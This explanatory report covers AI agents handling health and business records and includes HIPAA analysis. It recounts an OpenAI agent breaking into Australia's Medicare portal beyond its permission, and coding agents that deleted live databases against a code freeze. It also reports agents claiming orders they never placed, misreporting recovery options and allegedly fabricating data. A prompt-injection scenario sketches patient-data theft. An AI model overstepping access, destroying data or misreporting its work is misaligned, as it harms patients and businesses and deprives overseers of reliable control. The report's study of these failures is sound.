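The email was only one of the copies. A recipient who deleted it would not have deleted the transcript, which sat behind a link.

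### What the OpenAI agent reached in Australia

The Australian case began during internal training and evaluation, when OpenAI gave an agent the legitimate task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the national health insurance system, run by the agency Services Australia.

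Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that anyone could download statistics anonymously from the reporting service, a public website, so the agent was free to take some of the data it took. But the agent also found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. Nobody had given it access to anything beyond the public statistics.

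The accounts that OpenAI and the Australian government have given add up to the following.

| Type of data | Did the agent reach it? |
|---|---|
| Health statistics in aggregate form, public and non-public | Yes |
| A list of internal files | Yes |
| Internal program files and settings | Yes, in part |
| Passwords or other credentials | OpenAI found no evidence of it |
| Patient-level records or personal information | OpenAI found no evidence of it, and the government believed not |

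The only data the agent is known to have taken are aggregate statistics, meaning totals and averages, which do not identify any patient. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Headlines like this one make the break-in sound closer to people's medical histories than it was.

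Albanese's statement was provisional. OpenAI's first notice to the government, quoted in Information Age, said only that its review had found no evidence of access to personal data. By October, the company was saying outright that the agent had accessed no personal health records, as Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The finding is plausible because the agent was looking for spending figures on a site built to publish statistics, but it comes mainly from the company whose agent broke in. An agent that can run commands on a server may be able to do more than this one did, so the outcome was probably harmless partly because of what the server held and what the task required.

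Whether the agent had changed anything was disputed at first. Albanese said it had written files to an internal server, and Novaknown noted at the time that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, which became public later, says the model created "a small test file" and read it back, so Albanese was right about at least one file. The notice also says OpenAI found no sign of deleted data or continuing access.

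The evidence that the agent tried to hide its activity is much weaker. Bettelheim cites the Cloud Security Alliance for this claim. Neither the passages of OpenAI's notice quoted in Information Age nor the timeline drawn from the government's emails mentions concealment. This doesn't disprove the claim, since a short notice might well omit such a detail, but it remains unconfirmed.

The incident involved other sites besides the Medicare portal. The model reached four Australian government systems in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian and others. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave notice of a sixth government site.

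### Why Australia found out so late

The Medicare break-in happened on June 18, or early on June 19 in Australia. OpenAI's notice arrived 84 days later, on September 10. OpenAI itself didn't know about the break-in for up to 55 of those days. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the company reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by August 12.

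OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but concedes it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It then wrote to a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.

The government then lost time of its own.

- Services Australia's security team first saw the email on the afternoon of September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox.
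- The team began to test the claim on September 14 and confirmed the flaw the next day.
- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.
- Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny, although the email had offered a briefing.

Albanese made the incident public in New York on September 23. He said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The criticism is fair, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the break-in on its own. If OpenAI had not reviewed its old runs, the agency might still not know about it.

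OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which calls the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident". The company said the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. The case is therefore weak evidence of how an agent built on a released model would behave in a hospital. OpenAI also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

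On October 6 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company would now notify those affected immediately, "even with partial information". It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring while training new models. Kwon supported mandatory reporting of such breaches. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites by its own models, and that it would have reported any within days.

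Pearlman also quotes Kwon as calling the breaches "not super sophisticated". Kwon presumably meant this to reassure, but the portal's flaw required no login, so a human attacker could have used it too.

The government set up a task force and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. Information Age writes that the incident strengthened the government's case for introducing a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

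### The spreadsheet at Johns Hopkins Bayview

An employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview uploaded a spreadsheet of patient data to a public AI tool, Colon (2026) reported on October 25 in *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*. The hospital alerted 3,182 patients, according to Diaz (2026) in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*.

The fullest account is on a local news site of uncertain standing, in *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), which attributes its details to the medical center. It says an internal review discovered the upload. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026 and may have included:

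- names, medical record numbers and account numbers
- dates of admission and treatment
- the department that treated the patient and the names of the providers
- medications that staff had administered

The exposed data included no Social Security numbers or financial account details. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 also reports that no Social Security numbers were included, and adds that the hospital offered patients free credit monitoring (*馬里蘭州約翰霍普金斯醫院員工誤用AI工具，導致逾3000名病人個資外洩*, 2026).

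Credit monitoring is poorly suited to this data. It can alert people when someone opens an account in their name, which is hard to do without a Social Security number, but not when a stranger learns which drugs they received. For these patients, the medication list next to their name is probably the most sensitive part of the file.

The hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the uploaded file from the tool's history. It also asked the company that runs the tool to delete the information. The second request matters more, because clearing a user's history does not necessarily remove the company's own copies. The data was exposed, but it is unclear from the local site's account whether the company kept it, whether anyone there looked at it, or whether anyone misused it.

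This incident affected by far the most patients of the three, but AI played a smaller part in it than in the others. The employee could have caused a similar breach by uploading the file to an unapproved file-sharing site. However, a chatbot can clean up or summarise a spreadsheet in seconds, which gives employees an added reason to upload one. The Wolters Kluwer survey suggests that this temptation is common.

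### How these differ from an agent exporting charts

Hospitals fear that an agent they have approved and given access to identifiable charts will itself send those charts to someone with no right to them. No real incident has had all of these elements.

| | Ontario | Medicare portal | Johns Hopkins Bayview |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the tool got the data | A former physician's calendar invitation | A flaw in a public website | An employee's upload |
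| Did the organisation approve its access? | No | Only to public statistics | No |
| What moved the data | The tool | The agent | The employee |
| Patients affected | 7 | None known | 3,182 |
| Who noticed | Probably recipients of the email | OpenAI, up to 55 days later | The hospital, in an internal review |

The Ontario tool sent identifiable health information to people who should not have had it, though no one told it to send that email. A hospital that approved a similar assistant could have the same leak if its invitation lists were out of date. The Medicare case shows that an agent can go beyond its task without any planted text. A hospital's agent starts with far more access than the Medicare agent had, so going beyond its task could expose patient data without a break-in.

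The exposure of Catholic Health's patients through Serviceaide doesn't fill the gap, since it came from an open database and not from an agent.

A leak through an approved agent could also be harder to notice than any of these. Otter's leak was apparent to the 65 people who received its message, and OpenAI had records of its agent's activity and a reason to review them. If an approved agent sent a chart to one wrong address, the only recipient might be the person trying to obtain it.

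Robinson (2026), in *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, reports that Exabeam has called for closer monitoring of agents. Exabeam is a security vendor with a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sound for hospitals if someone reads the logs. Public breach notices are a poor substitute for monitoring because organizations don't have to disclose in them whether an agent was involved.

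## Can an agent alter or delete records without anyone noticing?

An agent with write permission could probably alter a single record without anyone noticing, because a false entry looks much like a true one. Large deletions are harder to miss, and people discovered the known cases quickly. In tests, agents still place wrong orders, create duplicates and report orders they never placed. There appears to be no public case of an agent corrupting a patient's chart, but such a change might never be discovered.

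### Why a changed record is a separate danger

An agent that changes a patient's chart can harm the patient even if no data leaves the hospital, whereas copying the chart leaves it intact for treatment. If the agent deletes the record of a penicillin allergy, a doctor may prescribe penicillin. If it changes a dose, a nurse may give the new dose within the hour. In a CRM system, an agent that merges the files of two customers with the same name may cause one customer's invoices to go to the other.

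Clinicians often have no time to question what a record says. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a case that did not involve agents. Staff treating a patient in cardiac arrest accidentally opened another patient's record, saw a do-not-resuscitate order in it, and let their patient die.

Hospital records also contain many errors, so a new one may not stand out. Duplicates make up roughly 5% to 10% of hospital records, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, and human error at registration causes up to 92% of them. Merging duplicates is an obvious job for an agent, but a wrong merge can overwrite one patient's data with another's.

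How easy a bad change is to spot depends partly on its cause. An attacker who plants text to make an agent record a false diagnosis will choose a plausible one. An agent that makes a mistake may enter something absurd, such as a dose ten times too high, which a pharmacist has a good chance of catching. An agent may also change or delete something to complete its assigned task, for example by removing a record that blocks an update. It then reports the task as done, so the user has little reason to check further.

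### MedAgentBench

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents read and write patient records, using 300 tasks written by two physicians. The simulated record system is a FHIR server with 785,207 entries for 100 patients, based on de-identified records from Stanford. Half the tasks only require looking up information, such as a patient's latest magnesium level. The other half involve changing the record, for example by entering a blood pressure reading, referring a patient to a surgeon, or checking a potassium level and ordering a replacement dose if it is low. Each agent got one attempt per task, because even one wrong action in a clinic can do harm.

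| Model | All tasks | Lookups | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 70% | 85% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 72% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 | 46% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38% | 34% | 43% |
| Gemma2 | 19% | 39% | 0% |

Nine of the twelve models did better on lookups than on changes. The number of steps also mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every one-step task but only 23% of those that needed three or more steps.

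Many of the failures would have harmed nobody. Gemini 2.0 Flash sent requests in an invalid format in 54% of cases, and models lost marks for answering in a full sentence when the task asked for a number. A model that failed 46% of the change tasks would therefore have put wrong orders in fewer than 46% of charts.

The benchmark also never carried out the changes. Its software only checked that a request was readable, then reported success to the agent. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, later sent the same order to two addresses on the benchmark's server that agents had used. One address created the order and the other returned an error. The benchmark would have reported success to an agent in both cases.

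### Newer scores

The 2025 scores are out of date. GPT-4.1 reached 91% on a second version of the benchmark, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. That version has a better prompt, tools for arithmetic and formatting, and a memory that adds instructions after each failure (*Medmarks*, 2026). *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for a released medical model and 93.7% for the best general-purpose model it was compared with. A version of the medical model trained specifically for these tasks reached 97.3%. Before that training, the model often chose the right clinical action but wrote a request that the server rejected, for instance because a field was missing.

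Agents do much worse on longer tasks. On *PhysicianBench*, whose tasks take an average of 27 tool calls, GPT-5.5 had the best result in May 2026. It completed 46% of tasks on an average attempt, but 28% in all three attempts. The best agent on *HealthAgentBench* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 57.3%, though that benchmark also covers other work, such as medical imaging.

In one common failure on *PhysicianBench*, the agent writes the correct action in its note but never creates the order. This is worse than a rejected request because a clinician who reads the note could reasonably assume that the test or drug has been ordered.

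### Errors that look like finished work

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran two weaker, open-weight models on MedAgentBench tasks and checked every step against a set of rules. A quarter of the 1,260 runs broke at least one rule. The most common problems were skipped laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and actions the agent reported but never submitted.

An agent can also put a false entry in a chart because it relies too heavily on a document. In one scenario in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), a scan report recommended an MRI of a mass on a patient's adrenal gland. A letter from the family doctor said that, according to the patient, another clinic had done the MRI and found nothing, but no report was available. The agent should have left the follow-up open and asked for clarification. Four of the six agents made a high-severity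 error when restricted only by permissions. That category included recording the question as assessed. Three agents still made a high-severity error after the researchers added fixed rules and a second model to check each action. In a real hospital, closing the follow-up could mean that nobody looks for the missing scan.

Technical faults can turn a correct action into a wrong record. Suppose an agent creates an order and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the agent tries again, it may create a second order, but if it doesn't, the patient may be left without an order. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 cases in which the entry had gone through but the reply was lost. With one small model, Qwen3-8B, automatic retries produced 51 duplicates, while the agent produced five without automatic retries.

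MedGuard, the researchers' safeguard, looks for a matching record before and after the write and repeats the write only if nothing new has appeared. It produced no duplicates in those 60 cases. But when the server was slow to show the new entry, agents using MedGuard failed all 60 tasks with each of the four models tested. Across all the simulated faults, MedGuard helped agents complete more tasks, but it increased the number of forbidden changes to records in at least four of the nine model setups.

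### Deleted databases

The best-known real cases involve coding agents, which write and run software, rather than agents connected to a CRM or EHR system. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

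The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked about it. Fortune (2025) reports that it wrongly told him a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, rollback covered database changes. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion.

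The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and headlines repeated the word. This is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

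A similar case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, used a single command to delete the live database and its attached backups in 9 seconds (AI Incident Database, 2026).

The agent had found a digital key that PocketOS created for managing web domains. Crane said nothing had warned PocketOS that the key could also delete data at Railway, its hosting provider, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. The last backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that rental shops had no record of who was collecting a car or who had already paid, and that PocketOS staff spent the weekend rebuilding reservations from payment histories and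 email logs.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the loss of reservations and customer records among the harms. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

Antipov (2026) describes another case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reporting that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. As the title suggests, the agent reported its own error. But an agent's account of what it did may also be wrong or missing, so someone has to check it against the system itself.

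These cases show that agents can destroy real business records without an attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells security for AI. None of this shows how often agents make small, wrong edits, which are much less likely to reach the news. In health care, Bettelheim mentions that doctors' orders could be altered if agents get broad access, but reports no case of it.

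### How one agent's error reaches others

A false entry can do more damage when other agents read it. In *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Journal of Medical Internet Research), Athni (2026) imagines an emergency department with three agents. The first reads X-rays and classifies broken bones, the second assigns rooms, and the third helps decide who gets treatment first and where staff go. If the first agent labels a complex fracture as simple, the other two may accept the label and give the patient a lower priority. A doctor then sees several systems that seem to agree, although all rely on one reading.

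Athni's article makes an argument but reports no measurements. It draws on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents repeated and amplified misleading posts. Athni acknowledges critics' view that human prompting drove many of Moltbook's most sensational discussions. Hospital agents also exchange different information from agents on a social network, so Moltbook is weak evidence of how often errors would spread in a hospital.

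The basic mechanism is still plausible because it needs only an agent that treats the chart as fact, and most agents have little other information to rely on. It also makes errors harder to repair, since correcting the fracture label does not automatically change the room assignment or the patient's place in the queue.

### Finding a bad change

Record systems have three main ways to trace a change. An audit log lists who opened or changed which record, and when. A version history keeps earlier versions of the record. Provenance fields show where an entry came from and can mark it as machine-written. FHIR defines formats for all three but doesn't require servers to keep old versions.

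Logs and version histories mostly help once somebody is suspicious. The log entry for a false allergy looks the same as the one for a real allergy, and nobody in a large hospital can read every line. A provenance label showing that an agent wrote an entry can help earlier, because a doctor who sees it may check the entry before prescribing. But the label will lose much of its value if software drafts most of the chart, since doctors can't double-check everything.

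MedAgentBench doesn't measure how well logs work in practice, because its simulated system has no enterprise logging. Logs are still essential, since running the agent again may not reveal what it did. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same tasks five times with a setting that adds randomness. Its orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it placed any, and in 28 of those the differences included clinical content such as the dose or the test. The researchers tested only small models and don't claim that larger ones behave this way.

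Software can search the logs for errors, but it needs more than the agent's final answer. Ghafouri took correct runs, inserted a single error into each copy, and tested whether six AI judges could find the 416 bad copies. Judges given only the final answer flagged bad and good runs at about the same rate, with false alarms on 56% of the good ones. They did much better when they were also given the agent's actions and the data the record system had returned. A majority vote of the judges, combined with a rule-based checker, caught 97% of the errors.

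That figure is encouraging, but the checker's rules covered a small set of known tasks, and a hospital would need rules for far more kinds of work. False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. If 1% of actions were wrong, only a quarter of the best single judge's warnings would be correct, and staff might learn to ignore the warnings. Judges most often missed misreported values, such as a laboratory result that differed from the one in the chart. The majority vote caught only 35% of these. Sometimes a judge noted the contradiction but still passed the run as safe.

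### Restoring a record that people have used

Restoring a backup works when a whole database is lost, but it is a poor way to remove one false entry from a system in constant use, because it also discards every genuine change made since the backup. A hospital that restored a day-old backup to remove one wrong allergy would lose a day of test results. It needs to reverse the agent's changes one at a time, which requires a version history and a list of what the agent wrote.

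A hospital can't simply erase a false entry. Clinicians may have relied on it when prescribing, and anyone who reviews their decisions has to see what they saw. Hospitals usually keep the entry and mark it as an error. Staff must then find out who read it before it was marked, whether anyone treated the patient differently because of it, and whether the chart went to another clinic in the meantime. A log that records only changes doesn't show who read the entry.

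A wrong merge is especially hard to undo. Once new results have gone into the combined file, someone has to work out which patient or customer each one belongs to.

### When the log names the wrong author

All of these methods depend on knowing what the agent wrote. But when an agent uses an employee's access, as Salesforce prescribes for outside agents, its changes look like the employee's own.

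Suppose a hospital finds that an agent working under a physician's login has been recording doses wrongly for two weeks. The audit log mixes the agent's entries with the physician's, and the version history names the physician as the author of them all, so nobody can list the agent's changes. A provenance field filled in from the login also makes the agent's entries look like a doctor's judgment, which colleagues and other agents have more reason to trust. The hospital must then either check two weeks of entries by hand or undo correct entries along with the wrong ones. The physician may also have to prove that they didn't make the errors.

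Timing alone may not show whether the agent or another person or program changed a record. When Zhan and colleagues had a second program write to the same records as the agent, they could not attribute all the resulting violations to the agent. On a busy ward, several people and programs may work on a chart at once.

When several agents share a login, the log shows that software made a change, but not which agent made it or who requested it. Ferrum Health, a clinical AI company, also warns in its summary of joint government guidance that shared credentials can let one agent pass as another. The log should record both the agent and the person it was working for. FHIR's provenance format has fields for both, but the software that connects the agent has to fill them in.

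## What does US health privacy law require when an agent handles patient records?

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to an AI agent much as it does to other software. A hospital that connects an agent remains responsible for the records, and the agent's supplier usually becomes responsible too. If the agent sends charts to a stranger, the hospital normally has to tell the patients within 60 days. The law is much less clear about how narrow an agent's access must be, whether the agent may work under a doctor's login, and what its logs must contain. The security rules are more than twenty years old, and regulators don't expect to finish a proposed update before July 2027.

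### Whom HIPAA covers

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act in 1996, largely to help people keep their health insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the act also directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if Congress didn't pass a privacy law in time. HHS issued the Privacy Rule, then later added a Security Rule for electronic records and a Breach Notification Rule. Its Office for Civil Rights enforces all three.

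These rules bind "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and providers that send bills or similar transactions electronically. Nearly every hospital qualifies. Identifiable health data that a covered entity holds is called "protected health information".

An outside firm becomes a business associate if it creates, receives, maintains or transmits this information on a covered entity's behalf. The status depends on the work the firm does, so a supplier can't avoid it by not signing a contract. A company that runs a hospital's agent on its own servers is a business associate because charts pass through those servers. According to ITECS's *HIPAA and AI in 2026*, HHS's cloud guidance generally treats a cloud provider that stores patient data as a business associate even if it can't read the encrypted files. But a firm that only sells software, which the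 hospital runs on its own machines, isn't one.

An agent often depends on several such firms. A hospital might buy a note-writing agent from a company that rents its model from an AI developer, which in turn rents servers from a cloud provider. Each firm that handles the charts is a business associate and needs a contract with the firm that hired it. The contract must limit what the firm does with the data and require it to protect the data and report breaches. It generally can't let a supplier use charts in ways the hospital couldn't, which restricts suppliers that want to train models on patient data.

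Contracts are harder to arrange when the agent chooses its own tools. An agent that can search the web might put a patient's name and diagnosis into a query. If the search company has no contract with the hospital, the query is probably an unlawful disclosure, much like the employee's upload at Johns Hopkins Bayview. A hospital can prevent this only if it decides in advance which outside services the agent may call.

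### How much of a chart an agent may read

Under the Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to what the purpose requires. The standard doesn't apply when a hospital discloses records to another provider for treatment, so the hospital can send a specialist the whole chart. But the standard covers use inside the hospital, even for treatment, so the hospital must decide which staff need access and to what kinds of data. Many hospitals let doctors open entire charts.

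It is sometimes clear that an agent doesn't need certain data for its task. A billing agent doesn't need psychiatric notes to code an X-ray, and an agent staging kidney disease doesn't need a Social Security number, though some of the models that Lee and colleagues tested looked up such numbers anyway.

It is unsettled whether an agent that helps a doctor may read everything the doctor may read, and HHS doesn't appear to have taken a position. HHS wrote the standard for people, whom a hospital can train, and can discipline for opening charts out of curiosity. One could argue that the agent is the doctor's tool and shares the doctor's access, or that it does a single task and should see only the data for that task. The narrower reading fits the purpose of the standard better, because the doctor doesn't choose what the agent opens.

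HHS originally proposed an exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination, according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. The revised Privacy Rule it published in November 2026 expressly lets hospitals share records with social services agencies and community organisations, but the standard still applies to this sharing (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). An agent that arranges meals for a discharged patient therefore can't forward the whole chart to the meal service.

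### Logins, logs and wrong entries

The Security Rule's technical requirements predate language models, but one of them mentions software. Under *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), hospitals must limit access to "those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". A hospital must therefore deliberately grant an agent access. Organisations that assign agents' permissions in an ad hoc or unapproved way, as many in Imprivata's survey did, would struggle to show that they had done so. It is unclear how the rule applies when an agent uses a doctor's login, because the hospital has granted access rights to the doctor but not to the agent.

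A hospital must also give every user a unique name or number so that it can track what each one does. Two doctors can't share a login, but the rule is less clear about agents, because it defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access" and software isn't obviously either. Read literally, the rule may not require an agent to have its own identity, but read according to its purpose it does, because a shared login defeats the tracking. Giving the agent a separate login satisfies both readings.

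Unique identification is a stricter requirement than some others in the rule. HHS's original explanation, reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, lists it as required but encryption as only "addressable". An organisation that finds an addressable measure unreasonable can document its reasons and use an alternative.

Audit controls record and examine activity. A hospital clearly has to log the charts an agent opens and changes, and it has to examine that log. The rule doesn't specify whether the hospital must also keep the text the model received and the tool calls it made. Without these records, an investigator may see that the agent opened a chart but not that a planted referral letter caused it to. Keeping them creates a second store of patient data that the hospital has to protect.

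The integrity standard requires hospitals to protect records from improper alteration or destruction. One technical method is a checksum, a number computed from a file's contents to show whether someone has altered them. A checksum can reveal tampering with stored data, but not a false allergy that an agent entered through the normal interface. HHS defines integrity as data not having been altered "in an unauthorized manner". A hijacked agent's entry would probably count as unauthorized, but a mistaken entry by an agent with write permission might not, although it could harm the patient just as much.

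All these measures are supposed to be based on a risk analysis, which must accurately and thoroughly assess the risks to electronic patient data. A hospital that connects an agent has to include it in this analysis and update the analysis as the agent gains new tools. After the published attacks on Salesforce and Microsoft products, a hospital would struggle to argue that it couldn't have anticipated planted text. The rule calls for "reasonable and appropriate" measures, which depend on an organisation's size and resources as well as the risk, but no regulator has said what success rate for attacks would be acceptable.

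### The delayed Security Rule revision

In January 2025, HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule that would, among other changes, make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory in most cases. Organisations would also have to list the AI software that touches patient data as part of their risk analysis, according to Paubox's *Where to get reliable information on AI and HIPAA*. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments. More than 100 hospital and provider groups want HHS to withdraw the proposal, which HHS expected to cost about $9 billion in the first year.

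The revision is still a proposal. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda now lists it as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), such dates are "not set in stone".

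In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, a trade group for EHR vendors, criticises requirements such as encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards", because the proposal doesn't name the standards. For now, no HIPAA rule expressly requires hospitals to keep an inventory of their agents, though it is hard to see how a hospital could analyse the risks of agents it hasn't listed.

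### When a leak counts as a breach

If an agent mishandles records, the hospital works through the Breach Notification Rule in roughly this order.

1. The hospital asks whether anyone acquired, accessed, used or disclosed protected health information in a way the Privacy Rule doesn't permit. Properly encrypted data is exempt. This exemption seldom helps with agents, because an agent reads records in plain text and may send them out the same way.
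2. It checks three exceptions. They cover a good-faith mistake by someone acting within their authority, an accidental disclosure between authorised people in the same organisation, and a disclosure to someone who couldn't reasonably have kept the information.
3. If no exception applies, the rule presumes a breach. According to the eCFR, the hospital can rebut this only by demonstrating "a low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". Its assessment must cover at least four factors: what the data was and how easily it identifies people, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk.
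4. If it can't rebut the presumption, the hospital must notify each patient without unreasonable delay and at most 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. D3Rx's *Breach of Unsecured PHI* emphasises that the clock starts at discovery, not at the end of the investigation. By comparison, Serviceaide dated its letter to Catholic Health's patients 175 days after learning of the open database.
5. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell HHS when it tells the patients. For smaller breaches, it can report to HHS after the end of the year. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, the hospital must also notify prominent media outlets there.

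The discovery date is the first day on which someone in the hospital's workforce knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. It can therefore be earlier than the day the hospital first hears of a leak. If an agent's log records a mass email but nobody reads the log for a month, HHS could argue that the notification period started when a diligent reviewer would have seen the entry.

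The exceptions fit software poorly. If an agent needlessly opens 600 charts but sends nothing out, the hospital may still have to assess the four factors. HHS has said that violations of the minimum necessary standard can count as breaches. The good-faith exception may not apply, because it covers workforce members and other people acting under the hospital's authority, and an agent is not a person and can't act in good or bad faith. The hospital could probably show a low risk if no unauthorised person saw the data.

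### An example with 1,200 patients

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a referral letter to a hospital. On January 4, 2027, the hospital's agent reads the letter and emails the names, diagnoses and Social Security numbers of 1,200 patients to an address the attacker controls. A security analyst notices the email on January 14. All the patients live in the same state.

The hospital can't plausibly show a low probability that the data was compromised. The data is sensitive and identifies the patients directly, the recipient is a thief, the email arrived, and a promise from the thief to delete the data wouldn't be credible. The assessment could turn out differently if the agent had mistakenly emailed the records to another hospital, which is bound by HIPAA and could confirm that it deleted them unread.

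| Who must hear about it | Latest date | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,200 patients | March 15, 2027 | Every breach requires notice to the people affected |
| HHS | At the same time as the patients | 500 or more people are affected |
| Prominent media outlets in the state | March 15, 2027 | More than 500 residents of the state are affected |

March 15 is the last permitted day, but a hospital that had its patient list and letters ready in February would violate the rule if it waited until then without a reason. If HHS decided that a diligent hospital would have noticed the email on January 5, the limit would be March 6. Whether the hospital must notify the media depends on the number of patients in each state. With 700 patients in one state and 500 in another, it would have to notify the media only in the first, because the requirement applies to more than 500 patients.

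The dates could also change if the supplier runs the AI agent and notices the leak first. As a business associate, the supplier has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital's own 60 days normally start when it hears, so patients could wait as long as 120 days. But if the supplier is legally the hospital's agent, which roughly means that the hospital controls how it does the work, the hospital's 60 days start when the supplier discovers the leak. Many hospitals avoid the problem by writing a much shorter reporting deadline into the contract.

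### What the hospital might pay

HIPAA penalties depend on fault. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) set the current rates in January. The White House budget office then cancelled the next adjustment because a government shutdown had prevented collection of the necessary price data, according to Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

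The table uses the rates in the eCFR's *§ 102.3 Penalty adjustment and table* and treats each patient as one violation. The regulation caps penalties at $2,190,294 a year for repeated violations of the same provision. HHS announced in a 2019 notice that it would apply lower caps at the three lower levels of fault. Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* still refers to that notice. The last column adjusts the 2019 caps for inflation.

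| Level of fault | Penalty per violation | Minimum for 1,200 violations, under the regulation's cap | Yearly cap under the 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know, and couldn't have known with reasonable diligence | $145 to $73,011 | $174,000 | About $36,500 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 to $73,011 | $1,753,200 | About $146,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | About $365,000 |
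| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

If HHS counted the email as a single violation by a blameless hospital, the minimum penalty would be $145. If it instead found uncorrected wilful neglect of three provisions, such as those on disclosure, access control and risk analysis, the maximum would be about $6.6 million for the year. A hospital that had skipped its risk analysis for several years could owe more.

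The level of fault would probably depend on what the hospital did before the attack. If it had analysed the risk and restricted the agent's tools but still lost the data, it would have a good case for one of the two lowest levels. If it had connected the agent without any analysis, HHS could call that reckless indifference, which counts as wilful neglect.

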